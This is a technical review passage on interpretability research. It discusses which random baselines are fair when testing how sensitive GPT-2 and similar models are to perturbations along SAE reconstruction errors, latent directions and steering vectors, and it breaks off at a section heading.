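Heimersheim and Mendel considered isotropic noise too weak a baseline because they had tried it and found that it behaved very differently from everything else. They used covariance-matched vectors instead. To test for sensitive directions, they moved each base activation toward either the activation from an unrelated text or a covariance-matched synthetic vector. KL divergence rose sooner when they moved toward the real activation, whether they moved in a straight line or rotated the vector. They took this as support for their prediction about feature directions.

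They also interpolated between one real target and two synthetic ones. The real target had the shortest plateau, as it would if it were a local optimum of sensitivity, but they cautioned that this tests only two of the many directions away from it.

The flaw lay in how they built the directions. To move from a base activation a toward a target t, one follows d = t − a, and this direction contains the negative of the base. If a and t have the same length r and are uncorrelated, so that a·t = 0, then

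‖d‖² = ‖t‖² + ‖a‖² − 2a·t = 2r².

After a fraction f of the path from a to t, the activation is (1 − f)a + ft. Half of the squared length of the full displacement t − a comes from t, which adds new content, and half from −a, which removes the original signal.

Real activations correlate because they share a large mean. The mean cancels in t − a, however, so the calculation applies to each activation's departure from the mean. Midway through GPT-2 small, two activations are 81.6 units apart on average, so a step of 40 units toward another activation removes about half of the base activation's departure from the mean. Rotating toward t has the same problem, because it also ends at t, apart from a possible difference in length.

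The small-perturbation formula shows how the subtraction affects the baseline. Write a′ for the base's departure from the mean. Averaged over targets, the sensitivity in a difference direction is approximately

[tr(AΣ) + a′ᵀAa′] / [tr(Σ) + ‖a′‖²].

For a typical activation, ‖a′‖² is about as large as tr(Σ). The result is then halfway between the model's sensitivity to covariance-matched noise and its sensitivity to losing what is specific to the current input. An SAE latent need not remove this input-specific information, so comparing it with such a direction is unfair.

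### What mixture directions changed

Lee and Heimersheim proposed mixture directions to fix this. Each direction is the difference between two activations, t₁ − t₂, neither of which is the base. They used both real and covariance-matched vectors. Subtracting t₂ still removes features, but mostly ones that the base doesn't contain.

They perturbed the residual stream after six of GPT-2 small's twelve layers, at every position of 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens. Each perturbation was a straight step of up to 101 units, and they measured its effect mainly by the mean KL divergence over all tokens. Difference directions had a larger effect than mixture directions for both real and covariance-matched vectors. Covariance-matched mixtures had a much larger effect than isotropic noise.

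Using difference directions, Lee and Heimersheim reproduced the earlier finding that the output changes more when moving toward a real activation than toward a synthetic one. But when they used mixtures, real and covariance-matched vectors had almost the same effect. In September 2024, Heimersheim added a note to the original report saying that he was less confident in its results on sensitive directions and that the baseline might largely explain them.

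In a longer post on the same experiments, Daniel Lee (2024) adds a check after two layers, close to where Heimersheim and Mendel had worked. Difference directions again produced a larger KL divergence than mixtures, but the L2 distance in a late layer was almost the same for both. How much the choice of baseline matters therefore depends on the measure as well as the layer.

The subtraction cannot explain the lost advantage by itself, because the directions toward real and synthetic targets both contain −a. To second order, both kinds of difference direction have the same expected response, which depends only on a′, A and Σ. The advantage must have come from larger steps, where the formula fails. One possibility is that a path toward a real activation replaces one coherent set of features with another and ends at a vector from which the model makes a confident prediction. A path toward a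 synthetic vector removes the base without putting anything coherent in its place, and a mixture leaves the base intact. If so, the 2024 result was real, but it was evidence about replacing one activation with another, not about the sensitivity of individual feature directions.

Real and covariance-matched mixtures produce nearly equal responses, but this is less informative than it looks. They have the same covariance, so the formula predicts the same average response to small perturbations. For larger perturbations, thresholds on individual features could make the responses differ, but only if the real mixtures concentrated their length in a few features instead of spreading it over a couple of hundred.

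### Gurnee's comparison with the new baselines

Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's experiment, and isotropic noise again produced far less KL divergence than SAE reconstructions at the same distance. Both kinds of mixture produced KL much closer to that of the reconstructions. After six layers, reconstructions from SAEs of varying sparsity produced nearly the same KL as covariance-matched mixtures. They conclude that SAE errors no longer look pathologically harmful.

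The agreement varied by layer. With the SAEs that Gurnee had used, Lee found that reconstructions produced less KL than covariance-matched mixtures in some layers and more in others. Lee suggests the cause could be the baseline, the SAEs or something peculiar to certain layers. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, summarise this work by saying that the effect disappears when the baseline is a difference between two random activations. This overstates the result, because the mixtures remove most of the gap on average but leave an unexplained dependence on depth.

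The trace formula suggests why a perfect match would be surprising. If C is the average of δδᵀ over SAE errors, their expected response is proportional to tr(AC)/tr(C), which need not equal tr(AΣ)/tr(Σ). An SAE trained to minimise squared error reduces its loss most by reconstructing the high-variance directions, so its remaining errors are probably spread more evenly across directions than the activations are. The two ratios can agree in one layer and differ in the next, because A, C and Σ all change with depth.

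Mixtures also differ from SAE errors in how much of the base they remove. Lee and Heimersheim defend mixtures on the grounds that SAE errors do not necessarily involve the original activation. But Engels and colleagues found that, in Gemma 2, a linear function of the activation could predict 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, and the prediction had a cosine of about 0.5 with the activation. If the predictable part makes up half of the error's squared length, and the rest has no component along the activation, then about an eighth of the error's squared length lies along the activation. An SAE error would then remove more of the base than a mixture, which on average removes none, but less than a difference direction. This component may be fairly harmless, though, since Gurnee could shorten activations with almost no effect.

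These results come from overlapping groups of researchers. Heimersheim co-wrote both the original test and its correction, and Gurnee helped Lee begin the analysis of SAE errors. The overlap doesn't make the correction less credible, since the researchers were weakening their own claims, but no separate group has yet repeated the rerun on larger models.

### What each baseline controls for

All the baselines in the table can have the same length as the perturbation under test, but they differ in which other properties they share with it.

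| Baseline | Direction | Controls for | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Any direction, with equal chance | Length only | The uneven spread of activations, so most of the noise goes where activations vary little |
| Covariance-matched difference | Synthetic vector minus base | Covariance and mean of the target | Removal of the base, and any structure in real activations beyond their covariance |
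| Covariance-matched mixture | One synthetic vector minus another | Covariance, without removing the base | Clusters and sparse combinations of features |
| Real difference | Another real activation minus base | Covariance, clusters and sparsity of the target | Removal of the base, and arrival at an activation with its own prediction |
| Real mixture | One real activation minus another, neither of them the base | Covariance, clusters and sparsity, without removing the base | The feature directions it contains, about half of them with a negative sign |
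| Averaged random difference | Mean of 30 differences between randomly paired real activations | Covariance, and the averaging that produces contrastive directions | Concentration in a few features, and the close similarity of matched prompts |

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim introduced the averaged random difference in 2026 as a control for contrastive directions. They built 40 of these controls from 10,000 five-token web texts, and call them their most stringent baseline because the controls supposedly lack only the shared concept. This overstates how closely the controls match the contrastive directions, which come from prompts written as pairs, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Random web texts differ from each other in almost every respect.

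Averaging also affects the two kinds of direction differently. The random differences partly cancel, so the average of 30 is about √30, or 5.5, times shorter than a single difference before the researchers rescale it. If each difference involves a couple of hundred features, the average can involve thousands, each with a small share of the length. In a contrastive direction, the part that all pairs share survives the averaging. A contrastive direction may therefore be more sensitive than the control because it is more concentrated, even if the model doesn't use the concept the researchers had in mind.

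### Matching the size of the perturbation

Perturbations of equal length can disturb the model by very different amounts. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* compares randomly rotating activations in Pythia-410M with rescaling them (changing only their length) so that they move equally far. Typical activations have lengths of 15 to 25. At a displacement of 1, rotation raised the model's loss 42.9 times as much as rescaling did, but at a displacement of 20 it raised the loss only 1.4 times as much. The pattern was different in models with RMSNorm, a variant of LayerNorm that skips subtracting the mean.

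Since rescaling matters so little in GPT-2 and Pythia, one might match perturbations by the angle they turn the activation. Two perturbations can rank differently by length than by angle. For example, uncorrelated activations of length 58 are about 82 units apart. A straight step of 20 turns the base by 18° toward another activation and by 19° along a perpendicular mixture. At a step of 40, the angles are 44° and 35°, because the step toward the other activation also shortens the base. Difference directions could have a larger effect partly because long steps along them turn the vector further.

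Constant-norm perturbations give every direction the same angle, but they also remove part of the base. A rotation by θ multiplies the original component by cos θ, which removes 1.5% of it at 10° and 23% at 40°. This loss is the same for every direction at a given angle, so it doesn't bias comparisons between directions. However, a large rotation along a mixture direction is no longer a pure addition to the base.

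Another option is to match perturbations by their effect on the output. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) does this for steering vectors, which are meant to change one behaviour and leave others alone. It adjusts the strength of every vector, real or random, until each produces the same KL divergence on unrelated neutral prompts, between 0.09 and 0.11, and then compares their effects on the behaviour of interest. For small perturbations, this fixes δᵀAδ averaged over the neutral prompts, whereas matching by length lets it vary. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses the same kind of control and matches the KL for 94.7% of the random directions tried.

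This works for steering because the researchers match on one outcome and test another, but it cannot show whether a direction is sensitive in general. If Gurnee had lengthened the isotropic noise until it produced as much KL as the SAE errors, the gap in KL would have vanished by construction and reappeared as a difference in length. Where KL grows with the square of the perturbation's length, KL ratios of 2.2 to 4.5 mean that the noise must be 1.5 to 2.1 times as long as the SAE errors.

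### Averages and thresholds

A baseline can match SAE error on average and still differ token by token. If an SAE error produced a KL of 0.1 on nine tokens and 2.1 on a tenth, the mean would be 0.3, the same as for noise that produced 0.3 on every token. The SAE would then do most of its damage on a single token, which is close to what Gurnee saw in the single-token tests. Lee and Heimersheim compare mean KL in the rerun, so their result shows that the average damage is ordinary, but not that its distribution across tokens is. They acknowledge that a mean hides the shape of the curves. In individual curves, mixtures generally had more effect than isotropic noise, but the pattern was less clear-cut.

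Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim take the median over 30 prompts, which limits the influence of extreme cases. They note that the L2 response varies a lot from prompt to prompt, but much of this variation affects all directions alike. Comparing a direction with its baseline on each prompt and counting how often the direction has the larger effect is therefore more informative than comparing two averages with wide error bars.

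The comparison also requires choosing a threshold. Heimersheim and Mendel found that their fixed KL threshold separated real from synthetic targets less clearly than the curves seemed to by eye. A fixed threshold works if all the curves reach it at a reasonable distance. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first derived a single threshold from the responses to isotropic noise, but found that directions differed in sensitivity, measured by KL, by a factor of up to about 70. The least sensitive directions never reached the threshold, and the most sensitive crossed it almost immediately.

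The paper sets each pair's threshold at half the lower of its two peaks. This allows comparisons within a pair but makes comparisons with the baseline less reliable. If two random directions peak at 100 and two contrastive ones at 300, their thresholds are 50 and 150. The random pair could then have the smaller plateau-breaking angle even if it moved the output less at every angle.

### Whether a baseline made from activations is still random

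In July 2024 Heimersheim and Mendel used the difference between two real activations as a stand-in for feature directions, and called such differences "poor man's feature directions". A few months later, Lee and Heimersheim used differences between real activations as the random baseline. Both uses rest on the same equation. If an activation is a constant plus a sum of feature directions dᵢ with strengths fᵢ, then

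t₁ − t₂ = Σᵢ [fᵢ(t₁) − fᵢ(t₂)] dᵢ

and the constant cancels. A real mixture is random in the sense that nobody chose its features, but it consists of features all the same. About half of them have a negative sign, which may mean little to the model if they were inactive to begin with.

Covariance-matched vectors have this problem too. The covariance of real activations reflects the features that produced them, so noise with the same covariance is effectively a blend of nearly all the features at low strength. It also tends to overlap with any direction taken from the same activations. The typical cosine between two independent directions with covariance Σ is roughly √tr(Σ²)/tr(Σ). With the invented numbers used earlier, where 50 dimensions hold 90% of the variance, this formula gives 0.13, compared with 0.036 for isotropic directions in 768 dimensions.

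Luo and colleagues measured this overlap in Qwen3-14B for a contrastive steering vector intended to make the model less sycophantic. They compared it with 320 random directions of each of three kinds: isotropic directions, directions drawn from the eight dimensions in which activations vary most, and versions of the steering vector rebuilt after choosing at random which prompt in each pair counted as positive. All the directions had the same KL on neutral prompts, and the steering vector's effect on the behaviour was 4.23.

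| Random directions | Standard deviation of cosine with the steering vector | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 | 95th percentile of effect | Draws that beat the steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.014 | 0% | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Top eight dimensions | 0.338 | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Coin-flipped pairs | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

The steering vector clearly beat the isotropic directions, but it did not beat the coin-flipped ones at the strict significance level set in advance. The four coin-flipped directions that beat it had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it. Among the coin-flipped directions, the effect had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the cosine. These controls did well largely because they were similar to the steering vector.

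More prompt pairs would not solve the problem. Let u be the unit vector along the steering direction and gᵢ the difference for pair i. Flipping the signs leaves a component along u of about rms(gᵢ·u)/√n, where rms is the root mean square and n the number of pairs. But the whole coin-flipped vector also shrinks, to about rms(‖gᵢ‖)/√n. The factor √n cancels, so the typical cosine is

rms(gᵢ·u) / rms(‖gᵢ‖).

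This value depends only on how much of each pair's difference lies along the common direction. Here the formula gives 0.606, close to the measured 0.577. The simulated value was at least 0.44 in all 21 combinations of Qwen model, behaviour and layer.

An average over controls can hide this overlap. *How Far Can You Steer?* reports a mean gain of 0.124 for its steering vectors and close to zero for controls with shuffled labels. Shuffling produces directions that point toward the steering vector about as often as away from it, so their effects would cancel in the mean even if each one were large. The spread of the effects and the controls' cosines with the tested direction are more informative than the mean.

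The appropriate baseline therefore depends on the claim. A real mixture is a reasonable standard for testing whether SAE errors do more damage than ordinary variation among activations, because ordinary variation consists of features. When the claim is that feature directions are more sensitive than others, the features in a real mixture make the baseline more sensitive too. A tested direction that is still more sensitive than this baseline is good evidence for the claim, but similar sensitivity may mean either that the direction is ordinary or that the baseline contains much of what makes the direction special. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of cosines between the tested direction and its controls, which takes one line of linear algebra and no further model runs.

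## Reconstruction errors: which ones change the output

On average, the errors of GPT-2 small's sparse autoencoders (SAEs) change the model's output about as much as mixtures of other activations with the same length. Standard SAE training minimises mean squared error (MSE), the average of ‖e‖² over tokens, where e = x̂ − x is the reconstruction error. MSE depends only on the lengths of the errors, but the KL response to a small error is about ½ eᵀAe, which also depends on the error's direction and on the token, because A changes from token to token. The response to a larger error also depends on whether e crosses a plateau boundary.

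### Equal squared error, unequal damage

As a made-up example, suppose an error of length r produces a KL of 0.001r² up to a boundary at length 20, plus an extra 0.5 for every unit beyond it. One dictionary (the set of directions an SAE has learned) makes an error of length 10 on every token. Another makes an error of length 6 on nine tokens out of ten and length 26 on the tenth.

| Dictionary | Error lengths | MSE | Mean KL with no boundary | Mean KL with the boundary |
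|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 10 on every token | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Uneven | 6 on 90% of tokens, 26 on 10% | 100 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

With the boundary, the uneven dictionary does four times as much damage, and 92% of it falls on a tenth of the tokens.

Concentrating the error on a few tokens can also lower the mean KL. Suppose the KL jumps to 3 at the boundary and then stays there. A dictionary with errors of length 22 on every token would have a mean KL of 3. One with errors of length 15 on nine out of ten tokens and 53 on the tenth would have almost the same MSE but a mean KL of only 0.5.

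Reconstruction errors that don't change the output separately may change it together. If SAEs at two neighbouring layers each add an error of length 15, and the errors are perpendicular to each other, the combined error has a length of about 21, which is past the plateau's boundary.

Real errors vary systematically in size across tokens. In most layers of the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models that Engels and colleagues studied, a linear function of the activation explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the squared length of the error. Larger and smaller SAEs also mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly. Massive activations are one source of this variation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, on tokens with such activations, a standard SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active latents on the axis of greatest variance, leaving about one for the rest of the vector.

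The direction of a reconstruction error matters even when all errors have the same length. Deshpande (2026) proves in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same number of active latents but preserve different information. The proof uses a two-dimensional example in which each reconstruction gets a different coordinate wrong, so a linear readout of one coordinate works better on one reconstruction than on the other.

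It is harder to say how much direction matters in practice. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) perturbed GPT-2 activations in isotropic random directions and measured the change in cross-entropy loss, which is minus the log of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. The change correlated only weakly with the length of the perturbation and varied by up to three orders of magnitude depending on its direction.

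Some of that spread comes from the choice of measure. Unlike KL, the loss on a single token can go up or down, so some directions leave it almost unchanged. If the loss changed linearly with the perturbation, its slope would be roughly normally distributed over random directions. In a thousand draws, two or three slopes would be larger than three standard deviations in magnitude and two or three would be smaller than 0.003 standard deviations, a thousandfold range.

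The length of an error predicts its effect better when the effect is measured by KL. Picozzi removed single SAE latents from activations in Pythia-410M, which is the simplest possible reconstruction error. Across 303 removals, the resulting KL had a rank correlation of 0.896 with the latent's strength and 0.997 with the quadratic formula. The removals covered only 57 latents of one SAE.

### Extending the errors of ordinary SAEs

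Lee and Heimersheim tested how the model's response depends on the length of an error, using SAEs halfway through GPT-2 small. They started at the original activation and moved in the direction of the SAE's error e. At a distance of ‖e‖ they reached the SAE's reconstruction, and beyond that the perturbation was longer than the SAE's error.

For ordinary SAEs, the mean KL curve stayed close to the curve for covariance-matched mixtures. SAEs with a lower L0, the average number of latents active at once, made longer errors, and their errors also had a stronger effect at the same length. This may be because an SAE with few active latents has to leave out whole features, so its error points partly along them.

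Because the curves are averages over tokens, it is hard to tell whether typical errors cross a boundary. If the boundary came at length 15 for some tokens and at 60 for others, the average would rise smoothly even if each token's curve had a sharp step.

### Why end-to-end errors are long but harmless

Researchers can train an SAE to preserve the model's output rather than reproduce the activation. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-2 small in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They kept the language model's weights fixed, ran its remaining layers on the reconstruction, and trained the SAE to minimise the KL divergence from the original output, with a penalty to keep the latents sparse. A second version also penalised squared error in the activations at all later layers, so that the model would compute its output in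 a similar way. This was another Apollo Research project, and Heimersheim commented on a draft.

The table compares three of their SAEs that worsen the model's predictions by similar amounts. All three are at the layer that Lee and Heimersheim later used. GPT-2 small's normal loss on this text is 3.14.

| Training objective | L0 | Increase in loss | Length of reconstruction, relative to original |
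|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error at this layer | 69.4 | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| KL (end-to-end) | 27.5 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| KL and squared error at later layers | 36.8 | 0.12 | 0.56 |

The end-to-end SAE performs equally well with fewer than half as many active latents, but its reconstructions are less than a third as long as the original activations. Its error is therefore at least 69% as long as the original activation, whichever direction the reconstruction points.

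When Lee and Heimersheim stretched the errors of both end-to-end types, the KL stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. It stayed low partly because training directly makes the KL small at the reconstruction, which is one point on each line.

A large error can have little effect at that point because LayerNorm removes differences in length. If a reconstruction had exactly the right direction but only 31% of the original activation's length, the next block would receive almost the same input. The shrinkage still has some effect because it makes later layers' additions to the stream larger relative to what is already there. Shrinkage also doesn't account for the whole error. When Braun and colleagues rescaled the activations before comparing them, the end-to-end reconstructions looked much more accurate but were still worse than ordinary ones.

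The rest of the error can lie in directions the model hardly uses. Braun and colleagues found such a direction at layer 10, the one along which activations vary most. The component in this direction mainly distinguishes the first token of a text, where activations have extremely large norms. An SAE trained on KL and later layers reproduced the component well at the first token (a correlation of 0.996 with the original) but poorly at other tokens (0.262). When the researchers replaced the component at those other tokens with values from unrelated text, the KL was only 0.01, the lowest among the 30 directions with the most variance. The ordinary SAE reproduced the component faithfully, and it had a cluster of 593 latents pointing partly away from this direction, compared with two in the other SAE.

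The steep rise beyond 50 may be largely geometric. Suppose an activation has length 70 and its reconstruction is 31% as long, at an angle of 37° to it. (The 70 and the 37° are assumptions.) The error is then 54 units long and points mostly back toward zero. Moving along the error shortens the activation, so the activation's direction changes faster and faster. The table compares this with moving at right angles to the activation.

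| Distance moved | Rotation along the end-to-end error | Rotation along a perpendicular direction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5° | 16° |
| 40 | 17° | 30° |
| 54 (the reconstruction) | 37° | 38° |
| 70 | 83° | 45° |
| 80 | 112° | 49° |

Because of LayerNorm, the normalized input to later blocks would change little at first and then abruptly, even in a network without plateaus. Ordinary reconstructions keep 92% of the original activations' length, so this effect should be much weaker for them. Rotating activations toward the end-to-end reconstruction at constant length would show how much of the steep rise remains.

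Lee and Heimersheim report that, for end-to-end SAEs, a lower L0 gives a larger KL beyond a length of about 70. Their account of shorter lengths is inconsistent, because they say the effect reverses but then give the same ordering below 50, with exceptions. A reversal would not be surprising, because the SAEs' reconstructions lie at different distances from the activation. A step of length 40 might go past one SAE's reconstruction but stop short of another's. Comparing the SAEs at the same multiple of each one's error length would avoid this problem.

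A similar output also doesn't guarantee similar computation. After the purely end-to-end SAE, activations remained far from their original values at every later layer. Two such SAEs trained from different random starts also learned quite different latents, so there seem to be many ways to produce the right output. Penalising error at later layers largely fixed both problems. SAEs trained with this penalty still made larger errors than ordinary ones at layer 6, but the difference nearly vanished by the last layers.

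### Predictable and unpredictable errors

Engels and colleagues looked for different kinds of error within ordinary SAEs by splitting each error vector into a part they could predict linearly from the activation and a remainder.

Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the predictable part and on the remainder. The SAE trained on the remainder left more variance unexplained (59% against 54%), and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable by an automated test. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, the predictable part shrank as SAEs got larger at a fixed L0, while the remainder stayed roughly constant. They conclude that the predictable part contains more features that a larger SAE could still learn.

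But the two parts of the error seem to harm performance about equally for their size. The researchers inserted SAE reconstructions at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, corrected one part of the error at a time, and measured how much of the lost performance came back. Correcting each part recovered roughly the share they expected from its size, perhaps slightly more for the predictable part.

This test is coarse. The researchers measured error size by both length and variance, which give different expectations because two equal, perpendicular parts each have half the variance of the total error but 71% of its length. The result is still evidence against the idea that most errors lie just beyond a plateau boundary. If they did, correcting either part would usually bring the activation back inside the plateau and recover most of the loss. However, an average over tokens could hide a minority of errors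 that behave this way.

If part of the reconstruction error stays constant as ordinary SAEs get larger, and contributes proportionally to the damage to the output, then making them larger without raising L0 can only partly reduce that damage. A different training objective might reduce it further.

### Weighting errors by sensitivity

Minimising eᵀAe instead of eᵀe would weight errors by their effect on the output. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) notes that standard SAEs measure error by ordinary distance rather than by this metric, but does not compute the metric. No published SAE appears to use eᵀAe as its reconstruction loss.

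End-to-end training with a KL loss comes close to minimizing eᵀAe, since the KL is about half of eᵀAe for small errors. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025) derives the same relation for models that are sped up by setting some activations to zero and then training a correction with KL. Computing eᵀAe for each token also has little benefit, because tracking an error through the later layers takes about as much computation as running those layers on the reconstruction, and the KL from that run remains correct for large errors. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) points out that the quadratic approximation can be larger or smaller than the KL, so a loss based on it could be low even when an error crosses a boundary. Using a single matrix averaged over tokens would take much less computation, but it would ignore how sensitivity changes from token to token.

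End-to-end training also takes a lot of compute, but a small amount of it can help substantially. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M on squared error, then switched to a combination of squared error and KL for the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical training run. This removed 20% to 50% of the loss that the reconstructions added.

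Among the other repairs, adding a small trainable correction after the SAE gave about 60% of the improvement. Restricting the changes in the SAE's weights to rank 2, so that they could act along only two directions, still gave more than half. Combining methods added little because their benefits overlapped. Karvonen infers that ordinary SAEs share a source of error that is easy to correct, which suggests that a good part of the avoidable damage is concentrated in a few directions. In one comparison, fine-tuning on KL alone gave practically the same loss as fine-tuning on KL and squared error together. It left a much larger squared error, so the additional error was almost harmless on that text.

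Olmo and colleagues use sensitivity in a different place, when the SAE selects which latents to activate. Their gradient SAE starts from a common design that keeps only the k strongest latents. It ranks each latent by

zᵢ(1 + β|dᵢ·g|)

where zᵢ is the latent's strength, dᵢ its direction, and g the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the activation. The constant β is 100,000, which sounds extreme, but the average slope along a latent's direction was only 2 to 3 hundred-thousandths. A typical latent's score therefore rises three- or fourfold, while a latent with no immediate effect on the loss keeps its original score. The SAE still trains on plain squared error. The researchers had found that putting gradients into the training loss tended to be unstable and expensive.

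If we square g·e for every possible next token and average the results, weighted by the model's probabilities, we get eᵀAe for the prediction at that position. The gradient SAE uses only the token that actually came next, so it works with a noisy sample of the sensitivity. It also receives some information about the right answer, which may improve its reconstructions for reasons unrelated to the quality of its latents.

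At layer 7 of GPT-2 small, gradient SAEs had about the same squared error as standard SAEs but damaged the model's predictions slightly less, especially with many active latents. With 32 latents active at a time, 34% of the gradient SAE's latents were dead, compared with 43% for the standard SAE. Olmo and colleagues name activation plateaus as a limitation, because a gradient measured on a plateau doesn't show that the output changes steeply further out.

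Several other methods have similar names or mathematics but do something else. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the Jacobian to make the connections between two sets of latents sparse, not to weight reconstruction errors. Picozzi improves dictionary learning with a metric based on how strongly latents are active together. This metric contains no information about the model's output. Deshpande penalises errors that change what linear readouts can recover from the activations. A is a Fisher metric, but Deshpande states that this penalty is not.

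### What ordinary text does not reveal

All these objectives measure harm by the model's predictions, usually averaged over a collection of text. A common summary is loss recovered. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, defines it on a scale where 0 means the model does as badly as with the activation set to zero and 1 means it does as well as the original model. An SAE can score close to 1 and still noticeably raise the loss. For example, if zeroing the activation raised GPT-2 small's loss from 3.14 to 10, an SAE that added 0.14 would score 0.98.

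Averages can also hide rare failures. If an SAE drops a variable that matters on one token in 10,000, and the KL on that token is 2, the mean KL rises by 0.0002. Training would barely penalize the SAE for dropping the variable.

Deshpande's experiment on GPT-2 small is a real example. SAEs trained to preserve linear readouts had 1% to 3% lower KL on web text than matched ordinary SAEs with the same squared error. Deshpande then tested both kinds on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. In all three matched pairs, the SAE with lower KL was less accurate on this task, by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points.

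An SAE that better preserves the model's output does not necessarily have better latents. Karvonen's fine-tuning improved some SAEBench scores and lowered others. SAEs trained end-to-end from the start added a similar amount of loss but did notably worse on several tests of whether latents isolate individual concepts. Karvonen suggests that these SAEs might still be more faithful to the model's computation, which may be messier than the test designers assumed.

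The high-variance direction at layer 10 raises the same problem. Ignoring it after the first token barely affected the model's performance on web text, but Braun and colleagues did not check whether the model relies on it for other kinds of input.

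## Candidate feature directions: are they more sensitive than chance?

SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations from few latents, not to find the variables that later layers use. A latent could therefore represent a pattern in the text that later layers don't use. If so, moving an activation along that latent's direction should affect the output no more than moving it equally far in a comparable random direction. Researchers have tested this by removing latents, strengthening them, and adding them where they were absent, and have also tested directions that don't come from an SAE. Heimersheim worked on all the sensitivity tests described here except the earliest, which came from Anthropic.

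### Removing and doubling active latents

Jack Lindsey reported that test in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), using an SAE trained on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. For each latent, Lindsey sampled tokens on which it was active, multiplied its strength by 0 or 2, and measured the average increase in the model's loss. Removing a latent with strength f and direction d moves the activation by −fd, and doubling it moves the activation by +fd. Both perturbations have the same length, which Lindsey also used for the random controls.

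The latents had more effect than isotropic noise, and Lindsey concluded that they are high-leverage "levers" on the output. But removing a latent did far more damage than doubling it. Giglemiani and colleagues and Lee and Heimersheim both highlight this difference in their summaries. The result is preliminary. Anthropic asked readers to treat the update like remarks at a lab meeting, and Lindsey conceded that isotropic noise is arguably a weak baseline.

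The quadratic formula for small perturbations gives the same response for δ and −δ, so it can't explain why removal does more damage, but a threshold could. If later layers treat a feature as on whenever its reading is above one half, cutting the reading from 1 to 0 switches the feature off, while raising it from 1 to 2 changes nothing. Giglemiani and colleagues also report that dampening a latent had almost as strong an effect as removing it. With a threshold, even a fairly mild reduction would do this if it took the reading below one half. A severe reduction would be close to removal with or without a threshold.

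However, the softmax can produce the same asymmetry without any threshold in the layers. Suppose the model has two possible next tokens, and a single latent gives the first a logit lead of 2. The model then assigns the first token a probability of 88%. Suppose also that this token is correct 88% of the time. Removing the latent cuts the lead to 0 and raises the average loss by 0.33, while doubling the latent increases the lead to 4 and raises the average loss by only 0.13.

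Normalisation adds to the asymmetry when a latent is very strong. If a latent is as long as the rest of the activation and at right angles to it, removing the latent turns the activation by 45°, but doubling the latent turns it by only 18°. For a latent one fifth as long as the rest, the angles are 11° and 10°.

Whatever the cause, the result matters for the design of later tests because a latent can be important to the model and still appear to have little effect in an experiment that only adds more of it. It also means that a direction that subtracts something from the base activation has an advantage over one that doesn't. Lee and Heimersheim link Lindsey's result to the extra damage that difference directions do.

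### Adding a latent that was absent

In their own test, Lee and Heimersheim took activations from halfway through GPT-2 small and moved each one along the direction of a random latent that was inactive throughout the sequence but active on other text. They did this with latents from ordinary SAEs and from both types of end-to-end SAE.

The latents of every SAE raised KL more than isotropic noise did, which agrees with Lindsey. Covariance-matched mixtures were a stricter baseline: the latents of some SAEs raised KL more than the mixtures did, and those of others raised it less. Within each SAE type, the SAEs with lower L0 had more sensitive latents. Lee and Heimersheim say in the forum version of their work that latents already active in the text generally followed the same pattern.

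The model may be more sensitive to latents from sparser SAEs because they come closer to its own features. With fewer latents active at once, each has to account for more of the activation, which might favour the variables the model relies on most. Lee and Heimersheim point out another possible explanation, that these latents could be better aligned with the axes along which activations vary most, where the model is more sensitive on average. Comparing each latent with random directions along which activations vary as much as they do along the latent could separate the two explanations.

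The step sizes also make the result hard to interpret. A typical activation at this layer lies about 58 units from the mean. If it consisted of 31 equally strong, orthogonal latents, each would have a strength of about 10. Lee and Heimersheim compare directions in detail at lengths of 20, 40 and 61, about two to six times that strength. Real latents vary widely in strength, so this is only a rough guide, but the longer steps probably take most latents well beyond their usual range.

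Lee and Heimersheim compared one ordinary SAE with two end-to-end SAEs, each with about 30 active latents. Steps along the latents of the SAE trained on KL alone had the least effect. Short steps along ordinary latents also had more effect than short steps along those of the other end-to-end SAE, though the difference shrank as the steps got longer. Lee and Heimersheim had expected end-to-end latents to be the most sensitive, because end-to-end SAEs are optimized directly for their effect on the output.

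They caution that comparing SAEs at the same L0 may be unfair, because end-to-end SAEs need fewer active latents to preserve the model's predictions equally well. Ordinary SAEs with higher L0 have less sensitive latents, so comparing SAEs at equal performance would narrow the gap in sensitivity and might reverse it.

The test also uses end-to-end latents outside the setting they were trained in. The latents of the SAE trained on KL alone normally contribute to short reconstructions, but the test adds them to the longer original activations. Adding 20 units at right angles to an original activation of length 70 turns it by 16°, while adding the same 20 units to a reconstruction 31% as long turns it by 43°. After normalisation, the same step therefore has much less effect on the original activation than it would have on such a reconstruction.

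Another explanation from Lee and Heimersheim is that end-to-end latent directions are spread more evenly over the space. The SAE might achieve a low KL by using parts of activation space that ordinary activations rarely occupy. They call this potentially the opposite of what one wants from an SAE, but are unsure whether it also applies to the version trained on later layers.

### Building activations out of latents

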